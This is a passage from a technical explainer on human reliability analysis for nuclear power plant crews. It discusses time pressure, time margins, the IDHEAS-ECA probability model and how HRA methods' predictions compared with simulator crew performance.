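In IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst calculates the probability that the crew runs out of time and also rates "time pressure and stress", which the NRC lists among the method's 20 performance-influencing factors (its name for performance shaping factors). These are separate inputs because feeling rushed and running out of time can each happen without the other.

### Lateness, haste and stress

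Older methods often merge three effects of a short deadline: the crew may not finish, it may trade accuracy for speed, and it may perform worse because it believes time is short. Variants of the bleed-and-feed example separate these effects.

Suppose the crew doesn't know about the 13-minute window. It checks every reading, diagnoses the problem correctly after 12 minutes and completes the action at minute 15. The action is two minutes late, even though the crew made no mistake and felt no pressure.

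A crew that knows about the 13 minutes might stay calm but skip the cross-check that would have exposed the false flow reading. Because of this haste, it settles on the wrong diagnosis after four minutes and acts on it well before the deadline.

Suppose the crew has 45 minutes because it shut the reactor down by hand, but it remembers the 13-minute case from training. It is unlikely to act too late, but stress may still narrow its attention, and it may hurry unnecessarily.

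*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, compiled for the NRC by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, uses "time pressure" only for perceived urgency. According to the report, time pressure can arise even when time is adequate, for example if training rewards quick, assertive decisions and leaves operators reluctant to question their first impressions. Its German maintenance data include one case, in 324 opportunities, of an operator departing from a time-consuming procedure to save time while refilling a nitrogen tank.

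The feeling of being rushed may also outlast its cause. Sussman, at Brandeis University, changed how rushed people felt by varying the pause between experimental trials. Lengthening the pause reversed nearly all the effects of having shortened it, but people remained stressed. If crews react similarly, telling them at minute 10 that they have 45 minutes may slow them down but leave them stressed.

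### Why faster answers are less accurate

Psychologists often explain the speed-accuracy trade-off with evidence-accumulation models. In a simple version, a person takes in one clue at a time. Each clue points to the right diagnosis with probability p and to the wrong one with probability 1 − p. The person keeps a tally and decides as soon as one diagnosis leads by n clues, which is the decision threshold. If the clues are independent:

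probability of error = 1 / {1 + [p / (1 − p)]^n}

average number of clues = n × (1 − 2 × probability of error) / (2p − 1)

The table compares fairly clear clues (p = 0.7) with more ambiguous ones (p = 0.6).

| Lead required | Clues needed, clear | Error, clear | Clues needed, ambiguous | Error, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.8 | 0.006 | 25.2 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 0.033 | 13.4 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.16 | 3.8 | 0.31 |

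When the clues are clear, lowering the threshold from six to four cuts the time taken by about 37% but makes errors five times as frequent. When the clues are ambiguous, it cuts the time by nearly half and only doubles the errors. Even in a model this simple, the error multiplier for the same change in threshold depends on how clear the clues are.

An experiment in IDHEAS-DATA fits the idea of a lower threshold. In it, 210 male undergraduates received five pieces of information about cars they might buy. Those who had 40 seconds to consider the information used an average of 2.3 factors in their judgement, compared with 1.5 for those told to work as fast as possible.

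Williams (2017), in *A proposed underlying source of human error*, finds it paradoxical that difficult tasks make people slower and more error-prone, while having to respond faster also causes errors. Williams, who created HEART, suggests that people process information in discrete packages and that errors depend on when they decide. The tally model explains both observations without this proposal, because difficulty lowers p and haste lowers n. *Under pressure in the Eriksen flanker task*, an experiment on people's reactions at different levels of time pressure, starts from the view that possible actions compete, and that the response depends on both the outcome of this competition and the urgency to respond. In the tally model, greater urgency could mean that the threshold falls as the deadline approaches.

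Stress might instead lower p, if an anxious person reads the clues less well. With the threshold still at four, lowering p from 0.7 to 0.6 makes errors five times as frequent and decisions slower. Response times could therefore help to distinguish a hurried crew from one whose thinking has deteriorated, although a real crew may well be both.

If a faulty instrument makes most clues misleading, waiting for a larger lead makes error more likely. With p at 0.4, raising the required lead from two to six increases the probability of error from 0.69 to 0.92.

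### Error rates with and without time pressure

The IDHEAS-DATA figures here come from the draft that preceded the NRC's January 2025 edition, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), so individual values may have changed. The first five rows give error rates, and the last four give error counts.

| Task and participants | Without pressure | With pressure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple geometric analogies, college students | 0.012 | 0.046 | 3.8 |
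| Complex geometric analogies, same students | 0.083 | 0.375 | 4.5 |
| Diagnosing written cases, senior medical residents | 0.49 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Matching photos of the same face, students | 0.22 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| Telling different faces apart, same students | 0.30 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| Recognising maintenance problems after a written handover, aviation students | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| The same after a face-to-face handover | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
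| Skill-based errors after a written handover | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Skill-based errors after a face-to-face handover | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The analogy study by Leon and Revelle comes closest to a pure test of feeling rushed. They told 120 students that each problem would soon disappear and that an unsolved one would count as an error. Only 20% of the problems disappeared, and those stayed on the screen long enough to solve. However, the condition also threatened the students' self-esteem, so the ratios of about 4 do not measure the effect of time pressure alone.

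The experimenters put pressure on the medical residents by telling them after each case that they were behind schedule. The table lists 0.49 and 0.67 as error rates, which is more likely what they are. IDHEAS-DATA labels them as diagnostic accuracy, which would mean that the residents diagnosed more accurately under pressure.

For the faces, the table compares 10 seconds per pair with 2 seconds. The error rate for pairs of different faces rose from 0.30 at 10 seconds to 0.45 at 8 seconds, and further cuts in time made no consistent difference. The aviation students recognised fewer problems under pressure but made fewer skill-based errors. Students who had a face-to-face handover between shifts and worked under pressure missed fewer problems than those who had a written handover and no pressure.

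A meta-analysis of 125 studies by Szalma and colleagues, which IDHEAS-DATA also includes, found similar effects. Time pressure lowered accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations in perception and by 0.66 in tasks that required thinking, but hardly affected it in motor tasks. Across all their entries on time pressure and stress, Xing and colleagues report that error rates rise by a factor of 1.2 to 2 for detection and 1.5 to 7 for understanding and decision-making. For execution, many entries show no effect, and some show 10 to 20% fewer errors in skill-based tasks under time pressure. These ranges still include the influence of other factors.

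### How this compares with HEART's factor of 11

None of these ratios reaches 11, HEART's maximum multiplier for shortage of time. A HEART analyst would choose a proportion of 0.35 to reproduce the 4.5 for complex analogies and 0.04 to reproduce the residents' 1.4. The top of the range for understanding, 7, corresponds to a proportion of 0.6.

High baseline error rates limit how far a ratio can rise, but this explains only part of the gap. Comparing odds removes the limit, and the largest figure in the first five rows is then still only 6.6. A multiplier of 11 therefore looks high for only feeling rushed. It may still be reasonable for a severe, real shortage of time, which most of these experiments did not impose.

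It is hard to tell how much of this applies to a control room. The students worked alone for seconds or minutes on problems with one right answer. Reactor crews have procedures, training and colleagues who may catch an error, which should weaken the effect of haste. But the experiments probably produced much less stress than a real accident would, since students lose very little by failing an analogy and an operator may fear for the plant and his family. The experiments also scored a single answer, while a crew can revise its diagnosis when new readings arrive.

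That last advantage may be smaller than it looks. In another entry, five US crews made 65 errors in three difficult simulator emergencies. They recovered from 5 of 18 execution errors but only 1 of 17 errors of understanding. Time pressure seems to harm understanding most, and crews in this small sample were worst at recovering from errors of understanding.

Direct evidence from nuclear plants is scarce. Xing and colleagues found that none of the current nuclear performance databases records time pressure or stress. In the German maintenance data, staff forgot a step in 1 of 48 rarely performed tasks without stress and in 2 of 41 under moderately high stress. The rate under stress is about 2.3 times as high, but with three failures in total the difference could easily be chance, and the records do not include the kind of stress.

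### Counting one shortage twice

Double counting means raising an HEP twice for the same effect. A 13-minute window can legitimately raise it for two reasons, since the crew may be late or may make a hasty mistake. The analyst double counts if the time multiplier already covers hasty mistakes and they also raise the stress rating because of the same deadline. This is a particular risk in HEART, whose factor of 11 refers to errors people make when time is short.

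The analogies study also shows how much multiplying the effects of stressors can overestimate error rates. On complex problems, less anxious students had an error rate of 0.061 under relaxed conditions. The rate was 2.2 times as high for more anxious students under relaxed conditions, and 5.8 times as high for less anxious students under pressure. Multiplying the two effects predicts an error rate of 0.77 for more anxious students under pressure, but their actual rate was 0.386. On simple problems, the same method predicts 0.15, but the actual rate was 0.046. Adding the two increases instead predicts 0.42 for complex problems and 0.063 for simple ones. These predictions are much closer, and they fit the mostly additive effects that Baweja and colleagues found for other stressors. The comparison is imperfect because the pressure may have changed which students counted as anxious.

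In SPAR-H, the analyst counts each problem only once, so a real shortage of time goes under available time. The analyst then raises the stress rating only for a separate reason, such as a fire. It is unclear how to rate a crew that feels rushed although it has enough time, because SPAR-H's documents differ on which factor covers that feeling.

The IDHEAS methods build the separation into the calculation. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, which the NRC published in 2021, derives one probability, Pt, from the distributions of time available and time required. The performance-influencing factors affect a second probability, Pc, that the crew makes a cognitive error. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, likewise describes cognitive error and inadequate time as separate functions. The crew succeeds only if it avoids both:

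HEP = 1 − (1 − Pt) × (1 − Pc)

An actual shortage of time belongs in Pt, and perceived urgency belongs in Pc. The NRC makes a similar distinction for damaged parts of a plant, treating physical access and known dangers separately from their psychological effects, fear and distraction.

The data can still mix the effects of feeling rushed and being short of time. The students had enough time for the analogies, so that entry belongs in Pc. Other entries compare limited with unlimited time. If people in those comparisons failed because they ran out of time, using the ratio to raise Pc would count some of those failures twice.

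The bleed-and-feed example illustrates what haste does to each part. Suppose a calm crew has a median diagnosis time of 5 minutes and a Pc of 0.01, and that hurrying cuts the median to 4 minutes but quadruples Pc to 0.04. These values are stipulated. Taking Pt from the lognormal curve with a σ of 0.57 gives:

| Crew | HEP, 10 minutes for diagnosis | HEP, 42 minutes for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.12 | 0.01 |
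| Hurried | 0.09 | 0.04 |

With these numbers, hurrying is the better choice in the short window, because the late responses it prevents outnumber the mistakes it adds. In the long window, hurrying gains the crew almost nothing and makes failure four times as likely. This increase would be largely hidden in a SPAR-H estimate, because the credit for expansive time lowers the diagnosis HEP to 0.0001, and doubling that for high stress gives only 0.0002.

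An analyst can also make the opposite mistake to double counting, by combining the response times of hurried crews with the error rate of calm ones. This gives an HEP of 0.06 for the short window, which is too low for either kind of crew. Using calm crews' times with the hurried error rate gives 0.15, which is too high for either. The times and error rates have to describe crews working at the same pace.

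## Feasibility and time margin

Before estimating an HEP, analysts check whether the crew could perform the action at all. The crew needs enough time, a cue, enough people, a way to reach the equipment, equipment that works, and a procedure. If any of these is missing, the action is infeasible and the HEP is 1. The NRC's 2017 method for accidents that start at full power uses a similar list that also includes training, and it considers uncertainty in the times only after this check.

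In the bleed-and-feed example, the cue is clear, the switches are in the control room and emergency procedures cover the task, so the only doubt is whether the operators have enough time. In the simulator version, the false flow reading also puts the cue in doubt.

### Measuring the time required and calculating the time available

In *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability from the Convolution*, Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) note that analysts typically reduce the evidence from walk-throughs, training records and interviews to one figure for the time required, such as the mean, the maximum or the 95th percentile. With a single figure, analysts can miss the risk from slow crews and bad conditions.

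Walk-throughs and simulator runs both make the time operators need look too short. In a walk-through, operators know what they are supposed to find, and they may only point at a valve that they would have to turn in an emergency. Simulator crews have to diagnose the event, but they arrive expecting trouble. A plant also has only a few crews to time. In interviews, operators usually have to guess how long an action would take.

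Analysts can also underestimate the time required by ending it too early. Under the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, the time required runs until the plant reaches the condition that defines success. If success means bringing the reactor below a certain pressure, the time required includes the whole cooldown, which typically takes much longer than starting it.

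Engineers usually calculate the time available with thermal-hydraulic analysis, which models heat and water flow. The time available is how long a key quantity, such as the water level in a steam generator, takes to cross its safety limit if nobody intervenes. Sometimes simple arithmetic is enough. A tank with 300 cubic metres of usable water lasts 30 minutes if the pumps draw 10 cubic metres a minute, and an hour if only half of them run. Large computer models take so much work that the NRC considers several runs typically infeasible, except perhaps for actions that strongly affect the risk. A single run covers only one set of assumptions, which may be deliberately pessimistic, like the 3 hours in El-Shanawany's nitrogen example.

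Crews' actions also change the time window. Chang points out that operators who adjust the feedwater flow change when the water reaches its limit, and suggests that simulations in which crew and plant interact may suit this problem better. In the example, shutting the reactor down by hand lengthens the window from 13 to 45 minutes. It is better to calculate the two cases separately and weight them by how often crews shut the reactor down by hand, because a bell curve around the average of the two would describe a window that no crew has.

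The result of the feasibility test depends heavily on which crew time the analyst uses. The median crew in the example needs 8 minutes, so the 13 minutes available are enough. But if crews' times are lognormal with a σ of 0.4, the slowest 5% need more than 15 minutes, and the action is not feasible for them. The 2012 fire guideline favours using the slower time. Two analysts with the same data could therefore assign the action different HEPs, one about 0.1 and the other 1.

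### How much spare time is enough

The time margin expresses the spare time as a share of the time required:

time margin = (time available − time required) / time required

With 8 minutes required, the margin is 63% for the 13-minute window and 463% for the 45-minute one.

Fires led the NRC to decide how much time margin is enough. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged the cables of safety equipment and of its backups. From 1980 the NRC required plants to separate safety equipment from its backups with a barrier that resists fire for three hours or, where there were detectors and automatic fire suppression, with a one-hour barrier or 20 feet of clear space. In the early 1990s, a common barrier material turned out not to last as long as required. Some plants compensated by planning, without the NRC's approval, to send operators out to work the equipment by hand. The NRC began to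 write criteria for these actions into a rule, but dropped it because it would not have cut the number of exemption requests much. It published the criteria in 2007 as NUREG-1852, a reference for its own reviewers.

Since a person replaces a fire wall in these plans, the NRC wants the action to be reliable as well as feasible. A timed demonstration can show that an action is feasible. To call it reliable, the plant must show that different crews can dependably repeat it in time under varying conditions. A demonstration leaves out much of what could delay a crew in a real fire:

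- smoke, toxic gas, radiation and noise;
- trouble with instruments, equipment or radios;
- fires in places that the demonstration did not cover;
- steps that operators cannot safely carry out while the reactor is running;
- differences between people in strength, thinking and response to stress.

The crew should also have time to recover from a slip.

The criterion for this extra time is that the time available must be at least twice the time required, a margin of 100%. It came from an expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements. Only the 45-minute window meets this criterion. However, NUREG-1852 strictly covers actions outside the control room, and crews start bleed and feed from inside it, where smoke and blocked routes should matter less.

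The protection that a factor of two gives depends on how much crews differ and on whose time the analyst doubled. If the window is exactly twice the measured time and crews' times are lognormal, the probability of running out of time is:

| σ | Measured time is the median | Measured time is the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.007 | 0.00002 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

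A plant could therefore meet the criterion with a median time and still have about one crew in nine finish too late.

A percentage margin also works poorly for delays that don't depend on the length of the task. A 100% margin on a 5-minute task is 5 minutes, and replacing a broken radio could use all of it. On a 4-hour task, the same percentage adds 4 hours, though replacing the radio takes no longer. Setting a minimum margin in minutes alongside the percentage would address this.

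NUREG-1852 is a deterministic guide, so reviewers do not have to convert the time margin into a human error probability. Margins of 110% and 463% both pass, and a margin of 95% fails.

### The two probabilities in IDHEAS-ECA

In IDHEAS-ECA, analysts use distributions of times instead of single figures. The method combines Pt, the probability of running out of time, with Pc, the probability of failing through an error despite having enough time. Pc includes errors in carrying out the action.

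To get Pt, the software takes every possible length of the window, multiplies its probability by the probability that a crew needs longer, and adds up the results. If both times are lognormal, this reduces to:

Pt = 1 − Φ[ ln(median time available / median time required) / √(σr² + σa²) ]

Here σr is the spread of the time required and σa is the spread of the time available. In the example, the median time required is 8 minutes and σr is again 0.4. If σa is 0.2, the 13-minute window is probably between 9 and 18 minutes long.

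| Time available | Pt, 13 minutes | Pt, 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0.11 | 0.000008 |
| Uncertain (σa = 0.2) | 0.14 | 0.00006 |

Uncertainty in the time available raises Pt by about a quarter in the short window and sevenfold in the long one. The NRC warns that treating the time available as fixed underestimates Pt. This holds whenever the window is longer than the median time required, as it is for any action that looks feasible.

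With the same σ of 0.4, the HCR/ORE curve gave a failure probability of only 0.04 for the short window. In that method, the analyst subtracts a fixed 3 minutes for execution and applies the spread only to diagnosis. Here the spread applies to all 8 minutes, so a crew that is slow to diagnose is also slow to act. Real crews probably fall between these two assumptions.

Pt also removes the sudden jump in the feasibility test. If the median crew needed 20 minutes and had 13, the test would give an HEP of 1, but Pt would be 0.86 because some crews are fast enough to finish in 13 minutes.

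For Pc, the analyst divides the action into critical tasks and decides which of the method's five functions, from detection to coordination between teams, each task needs. Each function gets a base HEP, which depends on how familiar the scenario is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. The other 17 performance-influencing factors have weights (w) that increase it:

HEP for one function = base HEP × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / recovery factor

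Weights of 3 and 2 give a total factor of 4, whereas HEART and SPAR-H multiply them to get 6. Adding the effects agrees better with the experiments that Baweja and colleagues reviewed.

The recovery factor is 1 unless the crew has a specific way to discover and correct the error. The crew must be able to return to the failed step, and there must be a cue that something is wrong, someone responsible for watching for it, and enough time. The NRC gives no standard values for the factor. It warns against using it as a general reduction, because the base human error probabilities (HEPs) already come from people who checked their own work or each other's.

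Every function a task needs has a minimum HEP even under the best conditions, so a long window cannot reduce the total to something like 0.00000005. If Pc is 0.01, the total is about 0.15 for the uncertain short window and 0.01 for the long one. The total for the long window therefore depends almost entirely on Pc, and in 2021 the NRC still listed validating the parent method's HEP model as a subject for further research.

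### Choosing the distributions

The NRC's analysts have often had trouble getting plant-specific data, so they will seldom have enough measured times to fit a distribution. Two of the 27 data tables in the NRC's IDHEAS-DATA cover the spread of time required, and they contain only a small part of what the agency has collected. Analysts therefore have to assume the distribution's shape and width, and both choices strongly affect the result.

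A worked example by the NRC shows how much the shape of the distribution matters. The time required has a median of 20 minutes and a 95th percentile of 24 minutes, while the time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35 minutes. The table adds the 5th percentile of the time available that each shape implies.

| Shape for time available | 5th percentile, minutes | Pt |
|---|---|---|
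| Fixed at 30 minutes | 30 | 0.00013 |
| Lognormal | 25.7 | 0.0029 |
| Normal | 25.0 | 0.0059 |
| Weibull | 22.8 | 0.025 |

The three curves agree at the median and at the long end but differ at the short end, where a crew runs out of time. An analyst would do better to estimate how short the window could be and fit the curve to that. The NRC suggests using the lognormal as the base case and trying the other shapes as a check.

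The example also assumes that crews need very similar amounts of time, with a σ of only 0.11. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which the NRC asked to look into the treatment of time, found a larger spread when it fitted several distributions to completion times from EPRI's simulator experiments. The lognormal fitted best, with a σ of 0.28. Using 0.28 in the NRC's example raises the base-case Pt from 0.003 to nearly 0.09.

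PNNL turned this result into a rule for analysts who have only one figure for the time required. They treat the figure as the median and use a σ of 0.28. If it is a cautious figure that 95% of crews would meet, they first divide it by 1.585 to get the median. For the 13-minute window, a median of 8 minutes gives a Pt of 0.04. If the 8 minutes were a cautious figure, the median would be 5 minutes and Pt only 0.0004. So before using the rule, an analyst needs to find out whether an operator's estimate is a median or a cautious figure.

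The value of 0.28 looks low. EPRI's experimenters reported an average of 0.57 for pressurized-water reactor crews responding to an alarm, in the same series of experiments. The two values may describe different things, since a completion time includes execution, which probably varies less than diagnosis. But Chang also reports that the error factor for time required reached about six in these data. In a preliminary analysis, the spread was large for control room actions that take less than about 20 minutes and shrank for longer ones, for which an error factor of two seemed a reasonable bound. In the bleed-and-feed example, with the window fixed, these values give:

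| Error factor | σ | Pt, 13 minutes | Pt, 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.585 (PNNL) | 0.28 | 0.04 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Bleed and feed takes 8 minutes in the example, so the larger error factors may well apply. With an error factor of six, about one crew in eighteen would run out of time even in the long window, where the time margin is more than four times the required 100%.

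However, an error factor of six is probably too high for Pt. IDHEAS defines the time required as the time a crew needs when it makes no cognitive errors, but the data include crews that, for example, started with the wrong procedure and later found the right one. Their delays belong partly in Pc. Separating out the part caused by cognitive errors would mean going back to the records of each simulator run.

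Few data exist on work outside the control room, and the NRC warns that a σ of 0.28 may be too optimistic there. This lack of data affects work with the portable equipment that plants acquired after the Fukushima accident. Jefferson and colleagues propose starting from the ordinary variation between control room crews, then adjusting the distribution for the conditions of the particular action, using research on how those conditions affect speed.

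PNNL also consulted experts in a two-and-a-half-hour online workshop in July 2022, described in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024). Six experts, four of them from the NRC, each had about four or five minutes to answer each of three main questions. Two more replied by email. PNNL asked how analysts estimate times and what makes the estimates uncertain, but did not ask for numerical judgements. Analysts can therefore use the workshop as a reminder of sources of delay, but not as support for any particular σ.

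Analysts who do not trust any standard curve can instead enter five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. For time available, the software gives the range above the 95th percentile half the density of the range between the 75th and the 95th, so the distribution has a finite maximum. If it treats time required in the same way, a distribution with a median of 8 minutes and a σ of 0.4 would end at about 18 minutes, and Pt for a fixed 45-minute window would be exactly zero. That zero would result from how the software models the tail and would not be evidence that no crew would be late.

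In 2024 the NRC was still developing guidance on Pt. Until it is ready, Chang recommends a fixed time available for conventional PRAs, because little is known about how uncertain that time is. This is practical, but according to NRC guidance it gives an underestimate. Trying a few values of σa takes little extra work and at least shows whether the assumption matters.

### Stetkar's comments on the 2020 version

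John Stetkar, a risk consultant whom Chang thanks for his part in the project, sent the NRC 98 pages of comments on the 2020 version of IDHEAS-ECA. He did not ask for a formal reply, so the 2022 edition is the best evidence of how the staff responded.

In *Comments on RIL-2020-02*, Stetkar (2020) objected that the step for analysing uncertainty was missing from the overview diagram and blank in the summary table, which made it look like an afterthought. The table entry is complete in the 2022 edition. Analysts have to document the uncertainties, give important HEPs a distribution and test extreme values in the PRA. There is still no numerical guidance on how wide an HEP's distribution should be, but Chang lists this as planned work.

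Stetkar also thought that analysts would describe accidents too narrowly. The guidance directed them to the safety issues in the plant model, but in real events operators have also had to deal with injured colleagues and damage to equipment that has no safety role. An analyst who leaves this out will probably expect too much of the crew. The criticism applies to Pt as well as Pc, because every diversion takes time. The 2022 edition lists plant-wide distractions, competing demands and simultaneous events among the factors that can change the time required, although the staff may have included them for reasons other than his criticism.

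He also objected to the term "time critical." Plants use it for a specific set of actions in their procedures and training, so analysts might conclude that only those actions need a time window. The NRC no longer uses the term where it introduces the time calculation.

The parent method, IDHEAS-G, distinguishes 68 detailed ways in which the five functions can fail, while IDHEAS-ECA uses only the five functions. Stetkar understood the wish for something simpler but doubted that analysts could find the main causes of a failure with so few categories. IDHEAS-ECA kept the five categories despite this objection. According to Chang, members of an NRC working group were later unsure when they could leave understanding and decision-making out of an analysis, so the categories also needed clearer guidance.

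## Predictions compared with simulator crews

HEPs have predictive validity if they agree with how crews actually perform. They can match actual failure rates, so that about one crew in ten fails where the method gives 0.1. Or they can only rank the actions correctly, with higher HEPs for harder actions, even though the values are off. Suppose a method gives 0.001 and 0.01 for two actions whose true HEPs are 0.01 and 0.1. An engineer could still use it to decide which action to improve first, but a PRA that used it would understate the frequency of core damage tenfold in any sequence that depends on one of those actions.

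### Kirwan's test of three methods

Barry Kirwan, who later led the group behind NARA, and three colleagues tested the accuracy of HEP estimates in *The validation of three human reliability quantification techniques* (1997). Thirty British assessors took part, ten using each of THERP, HEART and JHEDI, a quicker method that Kirwan had developed for a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. Each assessor estimated HEPs for 30 tasks without knowing the true values, which Kirwan's team had.

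The estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases and within a factor of three in 38%. For 23 of the 30 assessors, the estimates correlated significantly with the true values. None of the three methods was clearly better than the others.

Coming within a factor of ten is a lenient test. If the true HEP is 0.01, any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 passes, so someone who wrote 0.01 for every task would score well without doing any analysis. The correlations are better evidence of skill. The two percentages also suggest how large the errors were. If estimates scatter lognormally around the true value with an error factor of about 33, 72% fall within a factor of ten and 39% within a factor of three. THERP gives most of its diagnosis HEPs an error factor of 10, which looks too small by this standard.

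### Two studies with licensed crews

In two later studies, analysts predicted how licensed crews would handle particular accidents, and the organisers compared the predictions with what the crews did in a simulator. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) summarises the larger one. Fourteen crews from a European plant worked through the accidents in the Halden Reactor Project's research simulator in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts submitted 14 analyses, using methods that included ASEP, HEART, SPAR-H and EPRI's decision trees.

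The crews faced two accidents, a ruptured steam generator tube and a total loss of feedwater. Each had a base version, similar to what crews meet in training, and a complex version with extra faults. The analysts could not visit the simulator or talk to the operators. They worked from a package of documents and sent in written questions.

*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes the smaller study, in which four crews used their own plant's training simulator. At least two teams of analysts applied each of the four methods, so that the organisers could separate the effects of the method from those of the team using it. The methods were ASEP, SPAR-H, EPRI's pair of CBDT and HCR/ORE, and ATHEANA, an NRC method in which analysts describe the ways a crew could fail and experts then judge the probability. This time the analysts spent two days at the plant,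 where they watched a crew in training and interviewed trainers.

Both studies were blind. The assessors saw no crew results until they had reviewed and summarised the predictions, and the staff who analysed the crews' performance did not know what the analysts had predicted. The Halden crews did not know the scenarios in advance. However, the Halden analysts discussed some of the tube-rupture results at a workshop before they made their feedwater predictions, so by then they knew more about how these crews worked.

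There were too few crews to rely on failure counts alone, so the organisers also ranked the events by difficulty, taking into account near misses and the trouble that successful crews had. At Halden, the assessors helped settle this ranking after reading the predictions. The NRC states that the predictions did not influence the ranking, but having it done by people who had never seen them would have been a cleaner test.

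### How many crews failed

*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* lists the failures in both studies. The table gives the deadline where it helps explain the result.

| Study and accident | What the crew had to do | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Halden, tube rupture | Shut off a leaking relief valve within 5 minutes, with its indicator showing "closed" | 7 of 7 |
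| | The same, with the indicator showing "open" | 0 of 7 |
| | Find and isolate the ruptured steam generator, complex version | 7 of 14 |
| | The same, base version | 1 of 14 |
| | Lower the reactor pressure, complex version | 2 of 14 |
| | The same, base version | 1 of 14 |
| | Cool the reactor system, complex version | 0 of 14 |
| | The same, base version | 1 of 14 |
| | Stop the safety injection, base version | 0 of 14 |
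| Halden, loss of feedwater | Start bleed and feed before the steam generators run dry, complex version | 7 of 10 |
| | The same, base version | 0 of 10 |
| | Start it within 25 minutes after they run dry, complex version | 0 of 7 |
| US, loss of pump cooling | Stop the reactor coolant pumps within a minute of establishing that their seals have lost cooling, then start a backup pump | 4 of 4 |
| US, loss of feedwater | Start bleed and feed within 45 minutes | 0 of 4 |
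| US, tube rupture after bleed and feed | Isolate the steam generator and control its pressure within about 40 minutes | 3 of 4 |
| US, tube rupture alone | The same, within 2 to 3 hours | 0 of 3 |

The contrast between crews was sharpest for the leaking valve. After a tube rupture, crews can lower the reactor pressure by opening a relief valve, then close it. In the complex version, the valve stayed slightly open, and the crew had to shut a second valve in the same line to stop the leak. All seven crews whose indicator showed "open" shut the second valve in time, but none of the seven whose indicator showed "closed" did. If the indicator had made no difference, the chance of all seven failures occurring in the "closed" group would have been 1 in 3,432, so fourteen crews are enough to establish an effect this large.

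But the time limit made failure almost certain for the second group. Their procedure moved on to other steps, and for most of these crews the reactor pressure was rising or steady, so it did not indicate the leak. Clearer signs appeared only after the five minutes. The result shows that operators rely on a plausible indicator when they have no reason to doubt it, which is less alarming than "every crew failed" might suggest.

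The time limit also affects the counts for isolating the ruptured steam generator. In the base version, all 14 crews isolated it, but one took too long and four others finished with less than two minutes to spare. A deadline two minutes earlier could have raised the number of failures from one to five. In the complex version, a steam line broke at the same time and the radiation readings that normally reveal a tube rupture failed. Half the crews missed the deadline, although all of them eventually isolated the steam generator. Most crews recognised the rupture from a rising water level rather than from the procedure's criteria.

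### False readings in the loss of feedwater

In the complex loss of feedwater at Halden, the procedure required crews to start bleed and feed once the water level fell below 12% in two of the three steam generators. Two of the three level readings had stuck above 12%, so a crew that trusted them would never start bleed and feed. The crews were also busy trying to restore feedwater with a pump they did not know was too weak.

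Only one of the ten crews realised that the readings were false and acted before the steam generators were empty, with 3% of the water left. Two other crews met the deadline only because their own actions had raised the reactor pressure, which is a separate reason for starting bleed and feed. A former shift supervisor, who rated each crew from 1 to 5, gave the crew with the correct diagnosis a 1 because it then waited too long to act. He gave one of the other two a 4. The three successes in ten are therefore a poor measure of how well crews can diagnose this fault.

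Observers saw no sign that most crews felt rushed to start bleed and feed. The crews failed because they misunderstood the plant's condition or prioritized another task. A response-time curve fitted to successful crews leaves out this kind of failure.

The four US crews also had a false reading during their loss of feedwater, yet all of them started bleed and feed in time. A likely reason is that only the flow reading was wrong, and the water levels they used to decide when to start were correct. At Halden, the false readings affected the starting criterion. An analyst who notes only "misleading instruments" for both events would miss this difference.

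The four successes do not help much in choosing between methods. For the 45-minute example, ASEP, SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA gave HEPs between about 0.001 and 0.01, and at any of these values all four crews would nearly always succeed.

### Why the failure counts are not HEPs for a plant

Both studies warn against using the failure counts directly in a PRA. By the NRC's calculation, ten runs without a failure are consistent with any HEP from about 0.0002 to 0.17. The strict success criteria also raise the counts, since many crews that missed a deadline still brought the plant under control. The organisers made some scenarios hard on purpose, because easy ones would have produced hardly any failures to compare with the predictions. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes the combinations of faults in these hard scenarios as plausible but rare.

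The Halden crews had three members, fewer than at their plant, and worked at computer screens instead of the panels they were used to. In the loss of feedwater, the operator who normally watches the steam generator levels had to cover for an absent colleague, which probably contributed to the seven failures. On the other hand, a simulator cannot reproduce the fear of a real accident, and one staff member played everyone outside the control room, which may have made dealing with them simpler than at a plant. The first set of differences would make errors more likely and the second less likely, and nobody knows the net effect.

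### The order was better than the size

Taken together, the predictions mostly followed the difficulty ranking. For the tube rupture, the analysts gave their highest HEPs to the two events with the most failures: the leaking valve with the false indicator and the complex version of isolating the steam generator. They gave the next two events lower HEPs, in the right order. The predictions did not clearly separate the five easiest events, on which the crews' results also differed little. In the US study, all nine teams correctly picked the plain tube rupture as the easiest event.

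Individual analyses did worse than this suggests. The NRC found that many of the Halden analyses did not rank the events correctly by difficulty. Some gave very easy and very hard events error probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. Pooling the analyses averages out such errors, but a real plant usually has only one analysis, done by one team using one set of methods.

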